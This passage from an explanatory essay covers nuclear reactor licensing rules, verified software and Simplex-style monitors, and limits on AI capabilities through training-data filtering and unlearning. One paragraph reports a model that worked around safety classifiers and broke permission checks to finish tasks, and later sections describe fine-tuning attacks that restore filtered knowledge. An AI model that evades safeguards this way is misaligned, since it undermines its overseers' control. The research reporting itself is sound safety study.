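NRC guidance treats the target as a benchmark, not as a limit that separates acceptable plants from unacceptable ones. That caution is sensible because the graph shows only events from the applicant's own list, so it omits any event that nobody thought of.

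### A permit for a plant in Wyoming

TerraPower used this method for Kemmerer Unit 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming designed to produce 345 MW of electricity. The plant relies on functional containment. The NRC staff finished their safety review in December 2025, and the Commission authorised a construction permit early in 2026.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the plant would have no physical containment building and that NRC staff had put off a final judgement on whether the functional containment was adequate. He argued that if the NRC later decides it is inadequate, nobody will be able to add a proper containment to the finished plant. He also warned that boiling sodium could make the reactor's power rise quickly, the kind of feedback that made the RBMK dangerous.

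The NRC's procedure allows the delay. A construction permit needs only a preliminary design, and the company must prove the details before it gets an operating licence. But by then the company will have spent most of the money, and the NRC will be under strong pressure to accept a marginal result. Functional containment is the feature a regulator should be least willing to leave until the end, because if it proves inadequate, the company has to put a containment building around everything else.

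### Part 53 and the ban on relying on one feature

Kemmerer went through Part 50, the NRC's older licensing rules. A 2019 law required the agency to write new rules for reactors of any type by the end of 2027, and it finished more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The new rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. They set safety criteria for the whole plant and let the designer choose how to meet them, with a method much like that of NEI 18-04.

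Section 53.250 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defense in depth* (2026), requires a plant to have defence in depth to compensate for uncertainty in its analysis. The analysis may not rely entirely on one "engineered design feature", one human action or one programmatic control (such as an inspection or maintenance programme), however robust it is. This ban covers every licensing-basis event except design-basis accidents, which analysts use to choose the safety-grade equipment.

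The trade association asked the NRC to delete section 53.250, which requires defence in depth. The NRC (2026) refused in its replies to the 152 submissions on the draft. Part 50 builds defence in depth into its detailed requirements for water-cooled reactors, but Part 53 has no such requirements. The NRC thought that without section 53.250, an applicant might propose only to prevent accidents and do nothing to limit their effects, or the reverse.

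The agency made one change to the text, adding the word "exclusively", which had appeared in its explanation of the draft but not in the draft rule. Part 50 requires safety systems to work even if any one component fails. Part 53 is looser, because a component may fail without breaking the rule as long as the plant does not depend on it alone. One feature can therefore provide most of the protection if something else contributes, and the section sets no minimum for that contribution.

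#### The Union of Concerned Scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists supported the ban and asked the NRC to extend it to design-basis accidents. It also wanted the agency not to accept an inherent characteristic as the sole protection unless tests showed it was at least as reliable as an engineered active or passive system.

The NRC declined to extend the ban, reasoning that design-basis accidents have a narrower role in Part 53. It said it agreed with the limit on inherent characteristics but left the rule unchanged. It pointed instead to section 53.440(a), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements* (2026), which requires the designer to demonstrate every required design feature by analysis, test programmes, a prototype, operating experience or a combination of these.

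This gives the Union less than it asked for. Section 53.440(a) lists analysis as one option among several, so as worded it might let a designer rely on calculation without any new test. Relying on analysis alone had led the RBMK's designers to misjudge the void effect and Westinghouse to misjudge the AP1000's condensate. The section also does not compare the reliability of an inherent characteristic with that of a pump or valve.

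The section does include one requirement that would have helped in both cases. The demonstration has to cover how parts of the plant affect one another and the whole range of conditions in which the feature must work, over the plant's lifetime. A reviewer who applied this strictly would not have accepted a void coefficient that engineers had measured only above half power. The requirement's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how strictly the NRC's staff apply it.

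It is also unclear what counts as an "engineered design feature". The NRC says the phrase does not stop a designer from taking credit for inherent characteristics. But a core expands as it heats because of how engineers arranged its fuel and supports, and the coating on a fuel particle is manufactured. If the NRC treated these as inherent characteristics outside the ban, an applicant could rely on one of them alone, which the section seems meant to prevent. The NRC responds that the rest of the section still requires the applicant to deal with the uncertainty.

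#### The Breakthrough Institute

The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research organisation that favours nuclear power, made the opposite objection. It argued that a flat ban on relying on one barrier adds nothing if the applicant has already dealt with the uncertainty, and gave the example of events that should not release any radioactive material even if they happen. Its broader worry is that extra layers can add complexity without reducing risk.

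The worry is fair, as the safety part that came loose at the Fermi reactor showed. The NRC replied that the institute had misread the section, which requires only that no single feature be relied on for the whole range of events, not that every event have two barriers.

The NRC's position is stronger, mainly because the institute's version relies on the applicant's own estimate of the uncertainty. Hansson's argument for lifeboats applies here too, because that estimate can itself be wrong. But the institute's concern should affect which second measure a designer chooses, since a larger margin or regular measurements of the feature would add fewer new interactions than another set of pumps.

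#### Who writes the list

New York State complained that Part 53 leaves each applicant to identify its own licensing-basis events, which would make it harder for the public to understand what a plant had to withstand. The NRC replied that it had issued guidance on identifying these events and that each licence would state the events identified. These measures address the concern about public understanding but do not ensure that an applicant identifies every relevant event.

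The trade association also wanted to let applicants use a bounding assessment, a deliberately pessimistic calculation meant to cover every event. The NRC accepted this as a supplement to the list but not as a replacement, arguing that pessimistic assumptions hide which parts of the plant matter most. If an analyst assumes the cooling always fails, the calculation cannot show whether the valve or the heat exchanger deserves more maintenance.

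### Part 57 and the worst case

Five weeks after publishing Part 53, the NRC proposed a rule that does allow a worst case in place of a long list of events. The agency announced Part 57 on 24 April 2026 and published it on 1 May. It would cover microreactors and other reactors "with comparable risk profiles", and it has two entry tests:

- No one outside the site may receive more than 1 rem from a broad range of design-basis accidents.
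- No reactor may contain more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

According to Dickson and colleagues, the applicant may use a maximum hypothetical accident for the dose test. Analysts assume a deliberately pessimistic release, without asking what caused it, and calculate the resulting dose. Regulators have long used this approach for research reactors.

This resembles the strict test for the ammonia tank, in which every safeguard has failed and everything gets out. A microreactor is unlikely to pass that version. The dose from breathing in a passing cloud is roughly

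dose = amount released × dilution × breathing rate × dose per unit inhaled

A reactor that has run for a few months at 20 MW of heat contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ becquerels of iodine-131, one of the more dangerous fission products. A plausible dilution factor at a fence a few hundred metres away, in fairly calm weather, is 10⁻⁴ seconds per cubic metre. A person breathes in about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ cubic metres of air a second, and each becquerel inhaled gives a dose of about 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ rem. If all the iodine escaped, a person at the fence would receive about 560 rem.

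To stay under 1 rem, the plant can therefore release at most about 1/560 of its iodine, and less in practice because other elements add to the dose. Coated fuel could easily meet this limit while it stays cool. If one particle in 100,000 released all its iodine, the iodine dose would be about 0.006 rem. So analysing the maximum hypothetical accident still requires trusting a barrier. How pessimistic the analysis is depends on how much fuel damage the analysts assume, and to choose that figure they have to judge what could go wrong.

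The proposal also lets applicants use a "maximum creditable accident", the worst accident that analysts consider believable. This again relies on a judgement that can be wrong. Before 1986, people widely believed that the conditions for the RBMK's positive scram would never occur.

#### Ten tonnes of what?

Dickson and colleagues explain that the fuel-mass limit lets the NRC screen designs without a separate analysis of severe accidents. The limit is simple and an inspector can check it, but fuel mass is a poor measure of the hazard, because the heat that remains after shutdown and the amount of short-lived fission products depend on how much power the fuel has been producing.

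An HTR-PM module produces 250 MW from about 3 tonnes of uranium, while NuScale's original module produced 160 MW from roughly 9 tonnes. At the HTR-PM's power per tonne, ten tonnes of fuel would produce about 850 MW, and at NuScale's, about 180 MW. One day after shutdown, by the Way-Wigner formula, the first core would still give off about 4 MW of heat and the second about 0.8 MW. The NRC seems to be aware that equal masses of fuel can give off very different amounts of heat, since it asked the public whether to replace the mass limit with one based on how fast the core would heat up, or with an analysis of severe accidents.

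By these rough figures, both reactors would fit under the mass limit, although neither is what most people mean by a microreactor. The NRC chose not to set a power limit because good inherent features may justify a larger reactor. A participant quoted in a public meeting summary, NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026), said the NRC's advisory committee, ACRS, thought the resulting scope was too broad. This criticism seems right, because a short list of accidents is easier to defend for a reactor producing 20 MW of heat than for one producing 500 MW.

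The mass limit also applies to each reactor separately. Someone at the same meeting asked whether the dose limit would too, or whether doses from linked reactors would add up. The answer matters for a site where one earthquake could damage ten reactors, because ten doses of 1 rem make 10 rem. Chemical engineers have the same problem when they divide a large stock among adjacent tanks.

#### What the design must include

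Applicants would also have to show certain attributes. Two of them come close to requiring inherent safety:

- The reaction has to weaken when the reactor's power rises. An RBMK with well-used fuel would have failed this test, but one with fresh fuel would have passed at high power, so reviewers need to ask for the result in every state the reactor can reach.
- Highly reliable passive cooling has to keep the fuel within its limits after an accident.

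The reactor would still need devices that can shut it down rapidly. This is sensible, since even the engineers at EBR-II kept their emergency rods available while showing that their reactor could do without them.

In exchange, NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let one permit cover many sites or a large area, including places inside population centres, and allow remote or autonomous operation. The agency would also use targeted inspections instead of stationing inspectors at the plant. A smaller reactor in a city may endanger more people than a larger one in a desert, so the freedom to build in populated areas offsets some of the safety gained from the small radioactive inventory.

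The NRC's two positions on worst cases can be reconciled. If the worst possible release is tolerable, it matters much less which valve contributes most to the risk, and a short analysis is enough. But if the release is tolerable only on the assumption that a particular barrier holds, the plant needs the more detailed analysis of everything that could damage that barrier. It would be useful for Part 57 to require applicants to give the dose with their most important barrier badly damaged as well as with it intact.

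### The rules and the reviewers in late 2026

Part 57 is one of several rules that follow Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump in May 2025, which gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations. In July 2026 the agency proposed a much larger change to its rules on licensing and siting. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the 553-page proposal as perhaps the most consequential such overhaul in a generation. In September the agency proposed another overhaul, of licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

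The deadline passed in late November, and by the start of December there was no sign of a final version of Part 57 or the July proposal. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that in October the NRC called a different rule the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. A developer applying that winter could therefore use Part 50, its companion Part 52 or Part 53, but not Part 57.

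The NRC's October rule lets an applicant use an earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War to help show that its own design, including any inherent features, performs its safety functions. This could be valuable, because a reactor that has run is better evidence than a calculation. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that those departments accept the same level of risk as a civilian regulator, and feared that classified data would be hard to check. The NRC added a passage confirming that its safety standards stay the same and says it will still review each design independently.

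The regulator needs experienced people for that review, and it has been losing them. FedScoop reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most senior staff were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them. Judging whether a passive system works is harder than checking that a plant has the required number of pumps, so rules like Parts 53 and 57 require more expertise from the regulator than the old rules did.

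The NRC is also narrowing the work of ACRS, its committee of outside experts. When a commenter on Part 53 suggested a special panel to look for accidents that the usual analyses miss, the NRC replied that ACRS reviews new reactors and can point out overlooked event sequences. The committee had done this with the boron in NuScale's reactor. In November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the agency published a rule that limits the committee to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days.

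NuScale's problem was novel, so the committee would probably still have examined it. But the rule also treats off-site emergency preparedness as outside the committee's work, so the committee might examine the dose calculation behind a smaller planning zone but not the resulting emergency plan. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The NRC expects to save about $390,000 a year. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

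## Keeping the safety-critical software small enough to verify

Engineers who test a cooling system at several temperatures can usually infer how it will behave at the temperatures in between. They cannot do the same with software, because a program can work on a million inputs and fail on the next. The number of states a program can reach also soon becomes too large to test, as it did for a system with only 20 interacting parts. Designers who need to be sure of a program therefore put everything that must be correct into a small core and arrange the rest so that its faults cannot break the safety property.

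### The code everything else depends on

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that has to work correctly for a given safety or security property to hold. "Trusted" means only that the property depends on it. On an ordinary computer, the base includes the operating system's kernel, which has unlimited access to the hardware, so a kernel bug can corrupt any program or data on the machine. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel does only a few jobs, mainly separating programs' memory, sharing out processor time and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs.

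A core that small makes *formal verification* possible. This is a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification for every input, and a computer checks every step of the proof.

### What the proof of seL4 covers

The best-known example is the seL4 microkernel. The seL4 project finished its main proof of the kernel on 29 July 2009. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, with about 200,000 lines of proof.

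The team described the kernel's behaviour at three levels of detail. For the scheduler, which decides what runs next, the most abstract version specifies only that the kernel picks any program that is ready, or idles. The second version searches queues in order of priority, and the third is the C code itself. The proof shows that the second version allows everything the C code can do, and that the first allows everything the second can do. Engineers can therefore check many properties on the short abstract version and know that they hold for the C code.

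The proof makes no assumptions about what ordinary programs do, so it holds even if they are buggy or hostile. No program can crash the kernel, make it loop forever or compromise it with a malformed request.

Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up only 16 defects in the C code. The team found 144 more while verifying it, bringing the total to about one defect for every 54 lines. Most of the 144 were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

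The proof also rests on assumptions.

| What the 2009 proof took for granted | What that leaves open |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates C correctly | An error in the machine code; according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), later proofs covered this level |
| The assembly code and cache handling are right | Errors that only ordinary testing would find |
| 1,200 lines of start-up code do their job | A kernel that starts in a bad state |
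| The processor behaves as documented | Hardware flaws, and ports to processors the proof does not model |

The team also did not prove how soon the kernel finishes each request, only that it does, so a system with deadlines needs a separate timing analysis.

The specification may also be wrong, in which case a kernel that meets it will do the wrong thing. Klein and colleagues accept this, but point out that the abstract specification is easier to reason about than the C code and a third of its size when both are written in the same notation.

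Moving code out of the kernel does not always move it out of the trusted computing base. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that complex parts such as memory management lie outside seL4 and its proof. If a car's safety depends on its brakes coming on, the program that controls the brakes belongs to the base wherever it runs. A designer therefore has to work out the base separately for each property to be verified.

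### What a proof costs

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and research. Designing and coding the kernel took another 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take about six.

The work needed to change verified software varies widely. One new system call, which bundled several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A new type of single-use permission altered under 5 per cent of the code but took a further person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort, because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. The effort depended more on the number of connections than on the number of parts, as in a chemical plant.

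*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take 100 times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years. Ten separate modules of seL4's size would take about 110 in total, provided their interfaces are simple and the kernel isolates them from one another. The rule is rough, and *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the underlying finding more narrowly, as a relationship between the size of a property and the length of its proof.

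### A simple controller behind a complex one

Many useful programs are too complex to verify even in pieces. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a way to use them safely. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the method with the example of sorting a list.

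Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast one run in isolation, where it can reorder the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks that the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead. The final result is therefore always correct, and it usually arrives quickly. For a million items, the slow program needs about 500 billion comparisons, a good fast one needs about 20 million, and the check needs only one million.

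A controller for a vehicle or an aircraft is harder to check, because people may not know whether a particular steering command is the best one. Sha's Simplex architecture checks whether a simple controller could still recover after the command, which is easier to determine.

1. The complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out where the system would be after carrying it out.
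3. If the simple, verified controller could bring the system back to safety from there, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, until the system is well inside the safe region again.

Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller of its own and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range that the older laws can handle.

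### Stopping a vehicle in time

Take a delivery vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), whose simple controller can only brake. The brakes take half a second to bite and then slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance, from speed *v* with delay *t* and deceleration *a*, is

d = v × t + v² / 2a = 20 × 0.5 + 400 / 10 = 50 metres

Handing over at 50 metres from an obstacle would be too late, because if the monitor checks ten times a second, the complex controller could accelerate until the next check. At 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle would cover 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres a second, from which it needs 51.4 metres to stop. If the distance sensor can be off by 2 metres, the handover has to come at 2 + 51.4 + 2 = 55.4 metres, rounded up to 56.

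Each part of that calculation can be wrong. The speeds below are the vehicle's impact speeds if it hit a stationary obstacle, using the same illustrative figures.

| What is missing | What happens | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| A correct safe region | The road is wet and the brakes work half as well | 47 km/h |
| A dependable estimate of the state | The sensor first sees the obstacle at 30 metres | 51 km/h |
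| Time to switch | The handover comes 1.5 seconds late | 56 km/h |

The simple controller also has to keep working however the complex one fails. If both run on one processor and the complex program does not release it, braking is delayed, which is one reason to run them on a kernel like seL4. Braking also has to be safe. It may not be with a lorry close behind, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

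The monitor is an active safeguard, like the ammonia tank's high-level switch. A motor that cannot exceed 10 metres a second would cut the stopping distance from 50 metres to 15 without requiring earlier detection of the obstacle.

### Learned controllers, 2025 and 2026

A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so there is no engineer's specification to prove it against. Testing cannot make up for this at aviation's safety standards. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the target for transport aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes Simplex as the run-time assurance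 layer, which protects such systems while they run.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the architecture for a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. They used a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to keep the neural network apart from the monitor, the simple controller and the motors.

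For the pendulum, the monitor combined angles and speeds into one number, with 1 marking the edge of the region from which the simple controller could recover. The monitor switched to the simple controller when the number reached 1 and gave control back to the network only when it fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers did not keep swapping. It also switched to the simple controller if the network's answer was late. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The team left out the look-ahead step to save computing time, reasoning that the true safe region was much larger than their estimate. Leaving it out is acceptable for a pendulum, but a car would need the step.

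The rover could travel at about 3 metres a second and scanned its surroundings with a laser ten times a second. As it neared an obstacle, its monitor capped its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and then stopped it. The rover stopped short of a wall from nearly full speed, and when someone threw a cardboard box in its path, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. It also finished its 20-metre course without a collision when a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands.

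The rover's design has two weak points, though. The team made the side zones small because the corridor was only two metres wide, and justified this partly by the network's speed limit of 1 metre a second. That justification relies on the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed the limit. The "safe" virtual machine also ran a stripped-down Linux, so the trusted computing base was far larger than seL4.

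In the air, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the two controllers instead of switching between them. Their software repeatedly calculated how close a modified F-16 would come to its limits if it began a level 180-degree turn at once. The backup's share of control was

λ = e^(−βh)

where *h* is the remaining margin and β sets how late the backup steps in. With β at 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup 5 per cent of control, a margin of 0.5 gives it 61 per cent, and no margin gives it everything.

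In five flights in September 2024, the aircraft completed all 14 test points while a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It stayed inside its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Fourteen successes are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five. The system supervised a human in these tests. Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) records, but in a separate programme.

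NVIDIA says its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an AI driving system in parallel with a "classical safety stack". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of NVIDIA's driving software, and this evaluator presumably switches between the two systems. The software is driver assistance that a person must supervise, and NVIDIA's announcement doesn't report how often the safety system steps in or fails to.

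### Why language-model agents are different

Someone could write down the safe region for each of these machines as an inequality over its state variables, of which the pendulum has four and the F-16's simplified model has eight. An agent built on a language model, which reads email, edits files and runs commands for its user, has no such description. Its surroundings include every account it can reach and whatever the people it writes to will do next, and whether an email does harm depends on what it means and who reads it.

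Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its customer database, and adds a small verified program that blocks any command deleting more than 100 records. The program enforces that limit whatever the model does, but it would still allow a command that deletes the wrong 100 records, or fifty commands that delete 100 each. The company can add a daily limit and a list of protected customers, but it is then writing another list of rules that nobody can complete. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for vetting agents' changes to cloud systems, acknowledges that although its gate can enforce the approval procedure, judgements about whether a change is right remain probabilistic.

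An agent also lacks a simple controller to fall back on. Doing nothing is often safe for an agent, unlike for an aircraft, but it is not always safe halfway through moving data between systems. Nobody can take back a payment or a message once it has been sent, so the check has to come before every action that matters.

Some narrow rules carry over to AI, such as a spending cap or a ban on opening certain files, and designs that isolate agents from untrusted text use rules like these. A kernel like seL4 could provably prevent an agent from opening a particular file, but the proof would not cover what the agent does with the files it is allowed to open.

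## Limiting what an AI model is able to do

Nobody can list every harm a general-purpose agent might cause. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, therefore consider a full probabilistic analysis of such systems impractical, especially when an adversary adapts to each defence. They recommend strategies that engineers in other fields use when they cannot list the dangers. Kletz's strategy was to keep less of whatever can do harm.

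An AI model's dangerous capabilities, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, are the equivalent of a chemical plant's inventory of hazardous material. Developers first *pretrain* a language model, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. Further training turns it into an assistant. If the text explains how to grow a pathogen, some of that knowledge ends up in the weights, even if the assistant won't discuss it.

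### Same weights, different safeguards

Most of what developers call safety measures leave the inventory alone. Sorted by the four kinds of protection, the common ones look like this:

| Measure | Kind | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training text | Inherent | Nobody teaches the capability later |
| Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining | Passive, at best | The altered weights go on blocking the knowledge |
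| Training the model to refuse | Active | The model recognises a dangerous request |
| Classifiers that check requests and answers | Active | A separate program spots the danger in time |
| Usage rules | Procedural | People obey them |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, have the same inventory of capabilities but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), their weights are identical. Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cyber security, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

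If all of Fable's safeguards fail, its user has access to Mythos or something more permissive. The strict test for the ammonia tank therefore has the same result for both products. Anthropic applied something close to that test when it measured the model's underlying capabilities on a version without safeguards.

The pair's predecessors, released in June, worked in a similar way. Fable 5 passed certain requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said that the safeguards were triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Passing a request to a weaker model is a kind of substitution, but the protection is active because a classifier has to detect the request first.

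Unlike the ammonia in the tank, an AI model can also act to get around its safeguards. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions.

### Filtering the training text

The inherently safer option is to keep dangerous text out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for text related to biological weapons.

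1. They took 24,453 documents on the subject from WMDP, a public test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself.
2. They had a language model pick out key terms, and searched the whole training collection for them. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of the terms to need a second look.
3. A small classifier, which they had trained on examples labelled by experts and by a language model, read the remaining documents and removed those it scored as dangerous.
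4. They replaced the missing text, so that the amount of training stayed the same, and trained a model from scratch.
5. They trained a second model on unfiltered text for comparison.

The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did. A stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining collection.

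Filters remove a lot of harmless text because dangerous documents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 documents in a collection of 100 million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It misses 1,000 dangerous documents and removes about a million harmless ones, ten for every dangerous one it catches. Most of the harmless ones will probably be ordinary biology, since that most resembles the dangerous material.

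The models had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which is small by 2026 standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one until it answered half of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that standard tests may miss other effects of removing so much text.

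The researchers then tried to restore the withheld knowledge by *fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training. Resistance to fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and alter. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the withheld kind of text, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training could withstand.

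Such attacks are cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant afterwards, so a full recovery might cost more, but hardly enough to stop a determined group. The text may be harder to get than the computing. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and their contents are fairly harmless. People who understand real weapons work would have to assemble the dangerous equivalent.

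By the IAEA's strict definition, filtering does not make an open-weight model inherently safe, because a later event can bring the hazard back. Filtering comes closer to meeting the definition when the weights never leave the developer, as long as the developer doesn't restore the filtered knowledge in later training.

Filtering failed completely in one test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer with each. The filtered models did well because, although they lacked the facts, they could still read and reason about them. A search tool can therefore restore what the filter withheld. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous text, did block these answers. But no combination of protections stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

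### Anthropic's experiment and finer filters

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

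(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

The tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss from filtering. But the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing on the filtered subject, so the experiment gives little evidence of what filtering would remove from a model that knows the subject well. The experiment also did not include a test of whether fine-tuning would undo the effect of filtering.

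In a trial on synthetic examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was slightly better than a small classifier at spotting dangerous documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on the real training text, the filtered model's hazardous score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer should therefore judge a filter by testing the model trained on the filtered text, because the filter's score on sample documents can be misleading.

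A simpler problem is that a single document can mix wanted and unwanted material. A news report about a war may contain one paragraph on an outbreak of disease, and a filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove the whole report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model still read the unwanted words but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the words. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure.

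Filtering individual tokens out of the training data reduced a model's ability in biology less than filtering out whole documents, for the same loss of medical ability. With token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth.

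### Unlearning and what comes back

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would rather delete knowledge from one they already have. Unlearning methods are meant to do this with a little extra training. RMU, a common one, pushes the model's internal response to the unwanted subject towards random noise while keeping its response to other subjects steady.

These methods usually leave the knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even harmless training can undo them. When the researchers fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on ordinary encyclopedia text with almost no biology in it, the protection quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Safety Pretraining* that patterns learned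 in pretraining are hard to remove afterwards.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to suppress medical knowledge while the model was still being trained. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They compared four methods on models with about a billion parameters, measuring how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

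| Method | Extra error on medical questions before the attack | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during pretraining | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before the attack, the RMU model appeared to have the least knowledge of the four, but it recovered with only about one-fourteenth as much text as the model with suppression needed. Anyone who compared only the first column would have chosen the wrong method.

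Suppression is an improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as a few hundred research papers, and far less than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. The two figures are hard to compare, because O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can get better at that partly by picking up the papers' style.

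### Larger models

All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people worry about, so it matters how the results change with size. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They withheld virus proteins from models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger the model, the more it fell behind its unfiltered counterpart on viruses. Filtering hardly changed the models' ability on other proteins.

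The studies disagree about how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filter. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less, as a share of their original training. Glarou and Jaggi found the same trend. Their smallest filtered model, with 113 million parameters, recovered after 0.13 million tokens, roughly one for every 17,000 in its original training, and their largest recovered after one for every 200,000. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share. They gave every model the same amount of original training, whereas the other two teams gave larger models more. That explains only part of the difference, because the absolute number of fine-tuning tokens needed also rose with size in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, while it stayed roughly flat in Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models.

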